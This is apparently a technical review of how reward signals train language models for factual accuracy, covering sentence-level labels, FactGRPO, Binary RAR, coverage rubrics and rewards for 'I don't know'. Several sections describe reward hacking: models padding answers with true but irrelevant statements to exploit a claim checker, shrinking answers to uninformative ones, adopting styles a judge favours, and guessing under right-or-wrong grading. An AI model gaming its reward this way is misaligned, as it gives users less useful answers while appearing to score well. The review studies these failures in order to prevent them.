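Sentence labels are noisier than answer scores. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of true claims at random. Long, fully correct answers will all score about 0.90 in precision, so their ranking relative to less accurate answers will hardly change. But if a sentence has four true claims and all of them must pass, the checker will label it bad 34% of the time. Mislabeled sentences are probably also why FLAME's sentence filter failed.

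A more lenient rule can instead reward sentences that contain errors. The model card for *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, the released Llama-3 version, lists a training set whose name suggests thresholds of 0.8 for answers and 0.5 for sentences, rather than the paper's 0.75 and 1.0. At a sentence threshold of 0.5, the second sentence about Holm would count as good, and training would reinforce the wrong date of her directorship.

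CorVer's labels are noisy even without such a threshold. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, and 19% of those with a count of 20 or more were incorrect. Accuracy still improved, which shows that training can tolerate a good deal of this noise, at least when it also uses a reliable reward for the final answer.

*FARCA* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by assigning credit to the words that express each fact, so true and false facts in one sentence can receive different credit. It also estimates how reliable each verdict is by removing the most relevant sentence of evidence and measuring how much the checker's score changes. It gives less reliable verdicts less influence.

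Training on sentence labels can also be unstable. Huang and Chen occasionally observed this with fKTO and suspected that the factuality examples were too sparse among the general data. Another possible cause is a technical fault. In the training log for *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, the sentence-level KL estimate, which fKTO uses as its baseline, is "nan" (not a number) throughout. The loss stayed finite, however, so the fault may affect only the log.

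The same log shows that sentences labeled good became less likely during training. Their average log-probability on held-out data fell from −6.0 to −6.7, while that of sentences labeled bad fell from −7.6 to −8.6. The model learned to distinguish the two by lowering the probability of bad sentences more than that of good ones.

The most serious objection to judging each sentence is that a sentence can be true without making the answer more useful. Sentence labels don't reward covering the important points or even answering the question. Mask-DPO raised the FActScore of Llama-3.1-8B's biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues' run of FactTune, which gives each answer one score, reached nearly the same FActScore (38.0%) with 15.9 correct facts per biography.

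Separate labels also miss the effect of one sentence on the next. If a model invents a medal, it may go on to invent the ceremony, but the label for the first sentence doesn't reflect the second. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments with corrections, this effect accounted for more than half of the reduction in hallucinations. A score for the whole answer includes such consequences, though imprecisely.

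For these reasons, sentence rewards seem to work better alongside an answer-level reward than in place of one. When Fan and colleagues removed the reward for a correct final answer and kept the sentence rewards, average accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 30.3% for the untrained model and 37.7% for the full method.

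## How is a claim checker used as a live reward in online reinforcement learning?

FactGRPO, developed by Chen and colleagues, was the first method to train a model online on long answers scored by a claim checker. It needed a checker that takes seconds rather than minutes. It also needed a second judge to reward relevance, because a model can get a high score from the checker with true statements that don't answer the question.

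### What changes when scoring happens during training

Online training has to wait for the claim checker's scores, and VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues' online method scored four answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. Scoring those roughly 16,000 answers one after another would have taken 22 days. Online training doesn't necessarily involve more checking than DPO, though, for which they scored ten answers per prompt to build preference pairs.

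Live scoring also makes the checker's mistakes more dangerous, because the model can learn to write answers that exploit them. In offline training, a mistake can only change which of a few existing answers the algorithm prefers. Suppose a checker gives full marks to true but irrelevant statements, and one answer in fifty contains many of them. In online training, those answers score above their group's average, so the model learns to write more like them. Its next answers contain more irrelevant statements and earn more reward, which reinforces the habit.

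### Reasoning models that made more errors

Chen and colleagues wanted a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Existing reasoning models had learned to do so mainly through rewards for mathematics and code. They tested two of these models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were both less accurate than comparable models without reasoning. R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ had 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six sets. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen-2.5-32B (27.3 compared with 21.9), but R1 gave fewer than DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 compared with 30.7).

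A GPT-4o judge still preferred R1's answers over V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's over Qwen's 68% of the time. The judge compared how well the answers followed the instructions and did not look anything up.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the rewards for mathematics and code did not account for factual accuracy. The comparison can't confirm this, because the models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training. The figures cover only these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

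### The reward

For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is malformed} \\[4pt] \dfrac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the detail term and the judge's verdict contribute to the reward. An output is malformed if the model doesn't put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts.

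The biography of Inger Holm has 7 supported claims out of 10, so its first term is 7/11, or 0.64. The table compares it with three shorter versions, using $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the weights of Chen and colleagues' main model:

| Version | Supported / total claims | Reward if the judge prefers the reference | Reward if the judge prefers this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 7 / 10 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
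| Without sentence 4 | 7 / 8 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Sentences 1 and 3 | 5 / 5 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Sentence 1 | 3 / 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Plain precision would give the last two versions the same perfect score. The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours the longer of two equally precise answers. Amatya and colleagues point out that the reward therefore still encourages more claims when $\lambda$ is zero, as it is in the released code.

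The judge's verdict can change which version gets the higher reward. If the judge prefers the eight-claim version to the reference but finds the five-claim version too thin, the eight-claim version gets 0.88 and the five-claim version gets 0.83, even though the longer one has the wrong date for Holm's directorship.

To see when the first term favours adding a claim, let $p$ be the chance that the new claim is supported. The expected number of supported claims becomes $S + p$ and the denominator becomes $T + 2$, so the claim raises the expected value if

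$$\frac{S+p}{T+2} > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

Multiplying out gives $(S+p)(T+1) > S(T+2)$, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{S}{T+1}$$

For Holm's biography the threshold is 0.64, much closer to the 0.70 for plain precision than to the 0.23 for F1@20. A model trained on this term should leave out most of its guesses. But a claim that is almost certain to be supported always clears the threshold, even if it has little to do with the question.

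The detail term lowers the threshold a little. For Holm, the threshold falls to 0.63 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and to 0.56 with $\lambda = 0.1$. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds a smaller bonus.

### The relevance judge

Chen and colleagues added the judge after early runs produced detailed, accurate answers that were partly off topic. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model before this training. They prompt it to answer the question itself and then decide whether its own answer or the trained model's is better. They also instruct it to ignore length and factual accuracy, which VeriScore already covers.

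Using one model to judge answers and write the reference answers avoids running a separate copy for the references. The verdicts are probably noisy, though, because the judge writes a new reference each time, and its quality may vary. The judge may also favour its own writing. GRPO limits the effect of this bias because it only compares answers to the same prompt, so a judge that is equally harsh on all four answers doesn't change their ranking. But if the judge rejects all four, its verdict no longer distinguishes between them.

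Suppose the four versions of Holm's biography form one group and the judge approves only the two longer ones. The four rewards are 0.74, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.75, with an average of 0.80. Dr. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward, giving advantages of −0.06, +0.08, +0.03 and −0.05.

If the full biography were malformed, its reward would be −1 and the group's average would fall to 0.37. The one-sentence version, previously below average, would then have an advantage of +0.38. Formatting errors can therefore obscure differences in accuracy, which is probably one reason Chen and colleagues found online training more stable when the model had first learned the format by imitation.

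### Making VeriScore fast enough

The original VeriScore runs mostly one step at a time. Chen and colleagues' version extracts claims from all the sentences at once, sends out the web searches without waiting for each to finish, and then judges all the claims together. This cut the average time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. At five seconds each, even checking the 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 hours.

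The speed comes from using more hardware at once. Of the 72 GPUs, 32 H100s ran eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and judge the claims, 32 updated the model being trained, and 8 ran models that generate text. The single-model checker of Rajendhran and colleagues instead reduces the amount of work.

For the final tests, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which extracts and judges claims with different models than the training version does. This gives only partial protection against a model that has just learned the training checker's quirks, because both versions search the web in the same way and give credit for true but irrelevant claims.

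### The training stages

The team first tried using a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but the model couldn't do this reliably. They instead had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using examples from WildChat and from the part of LongFact not used for testing. The topics include how anti-reflective lenses work and how credit card interest is calculated. The team used about 3,000 questions for SFT and 4,000 for the later stages.

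For SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each question, guided by two handwritten examples of careful reasoning. In one example, about the Pech Merle cave in France, the reasoning includes names for the teenagers who discovered it but marks them as doubtful, and the answer omits them. The most precise of the ten answers became the training target, so the model learned from its own answers, as in FLAME.

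From there the researchers trained one model with DPO and another with GRPO. For DPO, they used the pair of answers with the largest gap in precision for each prompt, as long as the two differed in length by no more than about 10%. Without this limit, the more precise answers tended to be shorter, and DPO taught the model to write much less. About 3,700 prompts produced a usable pair.

The GRPO model trained on each prompt once. VeriScore checked only its final answers, so a false statement in the reasoning carried no penalty unless it appeared in the answer. By contrast, Li and Ng's FSPO scores the sentences of the reasoning. The GRPO model also had no search tool. In one published example, its reasoning mentions having "verified" a hospital's address before, but it could only recall the address from training.

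### Results on six benchmarks

The table compares the GRPO model with the untrained one. Win rates are against the untrained model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Benchmark | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% | 33.7% |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% | 32.5% |
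| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% | 30.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% | 35.0% |
| Average | 45.0% → 68.1% | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4% | 37.8% |

Average precision rose by 23.1 points, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Chen and colleagues also report 23% more supported claims. However, the untrained model's six scores for supported claims average 24.1, not the printed 23.5, which would make the increase about 20%.

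SFT alone raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer. DPO then raised precision to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, nearly matching GRPO on accuracy. The DPO model did much worse than the GRPO model on helpfulness, winning only 37.8% of comparisons with the untrained model.

More than 40% of the total gain in supported claims came from one benchmark, Factory-Hard, a set of questions that even the strongest models found difficult at the time. The trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 54.8% precision there, with 20.2 supported claims per answer, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 reached 22.3%, with 10.9 supported claims. The smaller model probably did better by replacing specific claims with safer, more general ones. Its training supplied no new facts, so it is very unlikely to store more facts about these subjects than DeepSeek-V3 does. This was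 also the only benchmark where GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers.

One pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows both effects. The untrained model invented many details, including that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left out most such details and added the hospital's street address. But it also wrote that the hospital had undergone "significant transformations, adapting to the needs of the city", which is true of almost any old hospital.

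Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because of its cost. Amatya and colleagues later reran the experiment with about a tenth of the training, and precision improved much less.

### What each part of the reward contributes

The team trained five models with different weights. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks:

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
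|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, even though Chen and colleagues had warned that rewarding precision leads to short answers. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped a little, but the derivation above suggests a simpler reason, that adding a claim that is almost certainly true always raises this reward. The win rate fell to 43.5%, which Chen and colleagues attributed to facts that were less relevant to the question.

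This row is also the fairest comparison with DPO, whose training pairs were chosen by precision without a relevance judge. With precision as the only reward, the online model's win rate was 5.7 points higher than the DPO model's. Adding the judge raised it by another 10.9 points. So about two thirds of GRPO's advantage in helpfulness came from a better reward rather than from training online. The study did not test DPO with pairs that the judge had also approved.

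Adding the detail term with a weight of 0.01 gave the highest precision, 74.5%, and 38.3 supported claims, so this model would have looked best on VeriScore's figures alone. However, its win rate dropped to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

The detail term may not have caused all of this. Going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward at this weight, while the first term rises by about 0.04. The model may have drifted further towards general statements in this run partly by chance. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs that could test this.

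The main model, which produced the headline results, was trained with a reward for precision plus a bonus from the judge. This reward has no separate term for detail, although the paper presents its reward as having three parts. Compared with rewarding precision alone, adding the judge's bonus lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The gain is fairly convincing because a small Llama model judged the answers during training and GPT-4o judged them in the test.

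With all three parts of the reward and $\lambda = 0.01$, the model wrote 3.8 more supported claims per answer than the main model, but also 2.0 more unsupported ones. Precision fell by one point and the win rate by 2.6. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable alternative for users who want more detail.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, supported claims rose to 44.2 per answer, but the win rate fell below 50% again. The reward for the judge's approval was too small to prevent this. Increasing supported claims from 32.8 to 44.2 adds about 0.029 to the reward, while the judge's approval adds 0.1. The model's chance of approval can therefore fall by up to 29 percentage points before the extra claims stop raising its expected reward. A larger $\mu$ might have prevented the drop in win rate, but the paper reports only runs with $\mu$ set to 0 or 0.1.

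The experiments also don't show how much the written reasoning contributes, because every trained model in the study reasons before answering. The gains might have been similar with the same reward and no reasoning. Reasoning and answers both became longer early in training and then levelled off. A language model that examined the reasoning found mostly summaries, definitions and comparisons, whereas reasoning about mathematics relies more on calculation and backtracking.

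### VeriScore rewards on other models

Two other groups have used a VeriScore reward as a baseline. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with one, apparently without a relevance judge, to compare it with Binary RAR, the all-or-nothing reward they propose in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. On two sets of long answers, the VeriScore reward reduced the share of incorrect claims from 61.9% to 40.6%, while DPO reduced it only to 53.4%. They attribute DPO's weaker result to its fixed data, in which even the preferred answers contain errors. But the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward and only to 53.0 with DPO. In the row for precision alone, accuracy also improved while helpfulness fell.

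In *Only Say What You Know*, the benefit depended heavily on the model. Average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Chen and colleagues used, and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B. It fell slightly for Qwen3-8B (65.6 to 65.2) and Qwen3-4B (60.6 to 59.9). The Qwen3-8B results don't necessarily conflict with the large drop in incorrect claims that the Binary RAR team measured, because a model that becomes more precise but writes less can keep the same F1@K.

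## Should an answer with one error earn partial credit or nothing?

FactGRPO's reward gives partial credit, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten keeps most of its reward. Binary RAR, first published in October 2025 by Chen, Asai and colleagues (a different group from FactGRPO's), gives no reward to an answer if retrieved documents contradict any part of it. In their experiments, this rule reduced errors more than partial credit did, and it did much less damage to helpfulness. The difference in errors was small on long answers from the larger of two models and much bigger on short questions. But the rule also encourages models to say less, and their model wrote very short answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

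### One check for the whole answer

The team took fact-seeking prompts from WildChat and saved up to ten web pages for each before training, dropping prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search selects eight extracts of up to 512 tokens from these pages. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads them together with the whole answer and looks for contradictions:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

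This takes one model call per answer, while VeriScore needs dozens. The judge's instructions allow both omissions and statements that the documents don't mention.

Inger Holm's biography would earn 0, because web pages give 1968 as the year she became director, not 1962. With that date corrected and the invented medal removed, it would earn 1. The claim about evening classes in Aarhus could stay, although VeriScore would count it as unsupported. The medal might also go unpenalized if the eight extracts didn't include the list of medallists, so the reward does little to discourage inventions too obscure for any page to contradict.

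An all-or-nothing reward probably needs to count only contradicted claims as errors, not unsupported ones. Of the claims that Song and colleagues had people label, the search results contradicted 2.8% and failed to support about 45%. If claims failed independently at those rates, a ten-claim answer would pass about 75% of the time when only contradictions count. If every claim needed support, it would pass about once in 400 attempts, so the model would almost never be rewarded.

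### What the binary reward encourages

Suppose each claim is correct with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the judge makes no mistakes. An answer with $n$ claims then earns the reward with probability $0.95^n$, which is about 60% for 10 claims and 36% for 20. Expected precision is 95% in both cases.

Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being correct multiplies the expected binary reward by $p$, so an extra claim can never raise it. The binary reward therefore gives no incentive to add filler claims, unlike FactGRPO's precision term. But it also gives no credit for useful detail. Even a claim that the model is 99% sure of lowers the expected reward by 1%, and the vaguer "director in the 1960s" is safer than "director in 1968".

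Long answers can also leave the model with little to learn from. GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of answers, and Binary RAR uses groups of eight. With 100 claims per answer, all eight would contain an error in about 95% of groups, so every answer in those groups would score zero and have zero advantage. Partial credit would still score an answer with two errors above one with ten. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify whether sources support claims, describes the same failure and avoids it by scoring the reasoning as well as the verdict.

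Graded rewards can also mislead. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a binary reward for physics problems after finding that a graded one changed the ranking of 14.3% of answer pairs within a group. Of those changes, 87% were between two wrong answers, and the graded reward gave credit for things like LaTeX formatting.

### How the KL penalty protects detail

The exact solution of the KL-constrained objective multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to add up to 1. With a binary reward, every answer that passes gets the same factor, so if a detailed, error-free biography was twice as likely as a vague one before training, it should still be twice as likely afterwards. In the 2026 version of the Binary RAR paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues show theoretically that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free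 ones.

Average length can still fall, because shorter answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose the starting model writes 10-claim and 20-claim biographies equally often. If each claim is 95% likely to be correct, 63% of the error-free biographies will be short ones. At 70%, which is more realistic for an obscure person, 97% will be short. So even the ideal solution shortens answers about subjects the model knows poorly, which may be what users want.

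Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) argues that when a model can't represent that solution exactly, a weak KL penalty pushes it to concentrate on a few answers that pass instead of keeping the original variety. The argument is general, and the paper illustrates it with a toy experiment rather than a factuality one.

When the Binary RAR team set the penalty to $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. With $\beta = 0.003$, it stayed informative. The ideal solutions for the two settings are practically identical, since both make the odds of a failing answer negligible, reducing them by factors of $e^{1000}$ and $e^{333}$. The penalty must therefore have mattered by changing the path that training took, so the theorem alone can't guarantee that answers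 stay detailed.

### Results on Qwen3

The main experiments compare five ways of training Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other, often obscure, subjects. The short questions come from PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Training | Incorrect claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten capability tests |
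|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, Binary RAR has a small advantage over the VeriScore reward, and almost all of it comes from biographies. There, 45.8% of claims were incorrect with Binary RAR and 51.7% with VeriScore. On other subjects the two were nearly equal (29.2% and 29.5%). The test extracted and verified claims with the same prompts as the VeriScore reward, which should have favoured that reward if anything. The gap was wider on the smaller Qwen3-4B (37.7% and 46.9%).

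The difference in helpfulness is much larger. The VeriScore reward lowered scores by 12.5 points on AlpacaEval and 3.8 on Arena-Hard, a similar test of open-ended answers, and these two drops account for most of its lower average. Binary RAR lowered each score by less than a point. Mathematics and coding scores changed little under either reward, but Binary RAR lowered scores by two points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

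However, the VeriScore reward in this comparison apparently lacked the relevance judge that restored helpfulness in FactGRPO. Binary RAR avoided a loss of helpfulness that a better partial-credit reward might also have avoided. The team also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps because longer training made the model less helpful, while Binary RAR typically ran for 2,000.

The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Removing claims at random would have eliminated nearly five correct ones, so the model was selecting what to leave out. AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, but their win rate barely changed, from 54.7 to 53.9 with a correction for length and from 59.4 to 59.3 without it.

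On short questions, Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions:

| Result | PopQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Accuracy on questions it attempted | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Accuracy when it had to answer | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

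The last row suggests that the model hadn't forgotten anything, but it did withhold some correct answers. Based on the published rates, the share of all questions it got right fell from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA.

The reward alone would favour declining every question, since declining always earns 1, while even an answer with a 99% chance of being right earns less than 1 on average. The KL penalty again prevents this by discouraging changes to answers that the model was already likely to give. Setting a lower reward for declining than for a correct answer creates an explicit confidence threshold for answering.

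### Is a binary reward harder to exploit?

A general-audience summary of the 2026 version says that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers." The run with the weak KL penalty contradicts this, at least for shorter answers. It would be more accurate to say that the binary reward discourages padding and that a sufficiently strong KL penalty keeps answers from becoming too short.

The best evidence on padding comes from a variant of Binary RAR that gives partial credit by rewarding the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. The model exploited this reward by adding true but less relevant statements, and AlpacaEval scores fell. If one of an answer's ten claims is wrong, adding ten correct claims raises the reward from 0.90 to 0.95, while the binary reward stays at zero until the model removes the error.

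Two other variants also made the model less helpful. One gave full reward to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5, and the team found that this reward was still sensitive to writing style. This variant doesn't really test all-or-nothing scoring, because an answer can earn full reward even if half its claims are unsupported.

The other version used Binary RAR's judge and documents, but the judge rated each answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned the styles that the judge rated highly. The rating reflected both the number of errors and the judge's confidence that there was an error, so two error-free answers could earn 7 and 10. A binary verdict leaves less room for the judge's preferences about style, which is probably an advantage when the judge is a language model.

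### Both rewards in another team's hands

Amatya and colleagues did not include Binary RAR in their reproduction. The nearest thing to an independent test is in *Only Say What You Know*, which uses Binary RAR and a VeriScore reward as baselines. Here the VeriScore reward does include terms for detail and relevance. The table gives average F1@K over five benchmarks, with the paper's own method, calibration-aware generation, in the last column:

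| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Results with the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward is consistently ahead. On Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR raised average precision from 60.2% to 62.7% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 76.2%, as expected from its incentives. But on biographies, precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had found a 30-point drop in incorrect claims with the same base model.

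A difference in checkers is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The VeriScore reward also barely changed this model, so the baseline runs may have been shorter or less well tuned. That makes them weak evidence against Binary RAR, but they show that its benefits don't automatically carry over to a new setup.

With Binary RAR, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7% to 81.0% while its precision stayed about the same (62.9% before, 62.6% after). This result is odder because the reward gives no credit for making more claims. The Llama models first needed extra training to reason in writing, which may have lengthened their answers.

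### Choosing claims instead of scoring answers

Calibration-aware generation avoids the choice between partial credit and nothing by keeping only the reliable parts of an answer. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. VeriScore then checks each step of the reasoning, and a step is labeled "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims is supported. GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. SFT then trains the model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer in a single output.

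In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 rated 96% of the rewritten answers as fully supported by the original reasoning and answer.

The cut-off for "reliable" expresses how much a wrong claim should cost. If including a correct claim is worth $u_1$ and including a wrong one costs $u_2$, it pays to include a claim whose probability of being correct is at least

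$$\tau = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

Cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best results. At a cut-off of 0.4, a wrong claim lowers the reward by two thirds of the amount a correct claim adds. Binary RAR gives no reward to an answer with even one wrong claim.

On Qwen3-8B, this training raised precision to 70.8% but lowered recall to 73.1%. A further stage, in which a larger trained model guides the smaller model's own answers token by token, brought recall back up to 76.8% and lowered precision slightly to 69.7%. Answers were 63% shorter than the untrained model's.

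The rewritten answers seem to matter most. Qwen3-14B averaged 73.1 with the full method, 69.7 without the reliability labels, and 68.0 when it trained on the original answers, barely above its untrained score of 67.5. But the model does use the labels. Its answers became longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they did the reverse.

The comparison somewhat favours this method because VeriScore both supplied the method's training labels and measured the results. The paper also doesn't report AlpacaEval scores for the two reward baselines, so it doesn't show which of them better preserves helpfulness.

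### Paying for what an answer should contain

Another remedy for brevity is to specify what a good answer should cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models write a checklist for each question and a third merge the lists. Each checklist, or rubric, has required and optional points. With $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points covered, coverage is

$$C = 0.8\,\frac{r_c}{r_t}$$

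Once the answer covers every required point, the optional ones can add at most 0.2 to the score. A biography of Holm that covers three of four required points scores 0.6. One that covers all four and half of the optional points scores 0.9.

The accuracy score $G$ is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Binary RAR, which tolerates unsupported statements. The most balanced reward adds the two scores and a small bonus, $J$, for beating the untrained model's answer in a comparison of general quality:

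$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,J$$

The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. The table shows averages over four tests of accuracy, plus the win rate on creative-writing prompts, which the training did not target:

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
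| $G$ only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| $G$, number of supported sentences, $J$ | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| $G$ and $C$ | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| $G$, $C$ and $J$ | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| $C$ only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding accuracy alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but made them shorter and less complete. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. In early runs on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the accuracy reward shortened answers drastically within a few training steps, and the team had to add a penalty for very short ones. The team lists no KL penalty among its training settings, which may be why brevity was a bigger problem here than for Binary RAR.

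The loss of coverage on Qwen3-4B is probably smaller than it appears in the table. In biographies written from memory, the untrained model's coverage was 0.39, and every trained version scored about 0.04, even the one rewarded only for coverage. This drop looks more like a difference in measurement than an effect of any reward. Excluding this test, the accuracy reward lowered average coverage only from 0.48 to 0.43.

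The results on the second model are clearer. The two rewards without a checklist raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to about 50% but cut coverage from 0.364 to around 0.2 (the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of the two did worse). The reward that combined $G$ and $C$ also reached about 50%, with coverage of 0.457. Rewarding coverage therefore did not reduce accuracy on this model, although creative-writing wins fell from 4.6% to 2.8%. Adding the quality bonus raised those wins to 5.8% but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 38.2%.

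Because $G$ is still all-or-nothing, the combined reward discourages guessing less when the answer is already likely to contain an error. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being fully supported and the checklist has five required points. If the judge counts a point as covered even when the statement about it is unsupported, covering one more adds 0.064 to the reward. Attempting another point then raises the expected reward if the model is at least 79% sure of the fact. If the answer has only a 20% chance of being fully supported, that threshold falls to 36%, and once an error is certain, further errors do not lower the reward.

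If $G$ were replaced with the share of supported sentences, every error would lower the reward. Wang and colleagues did not test that combination, since all their accuracy rewards used the binary score.

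## What should the reward give for "I don't know"?

For short factual questions, the reward must also score "I don't know". How that score compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Binary RAR gives the same reward for declining as for a correct answer. TruthRL and KnowRL give a smaller reward for declining, and both greatly reduced wrong answers, mostly by making models decline more often. But when Amatya and colleagues repeated KnowRL's training, four of their five runs produced models that declined almost every question.

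### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of naming the year in which Inger Holm became director. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and declining earns none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, declining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

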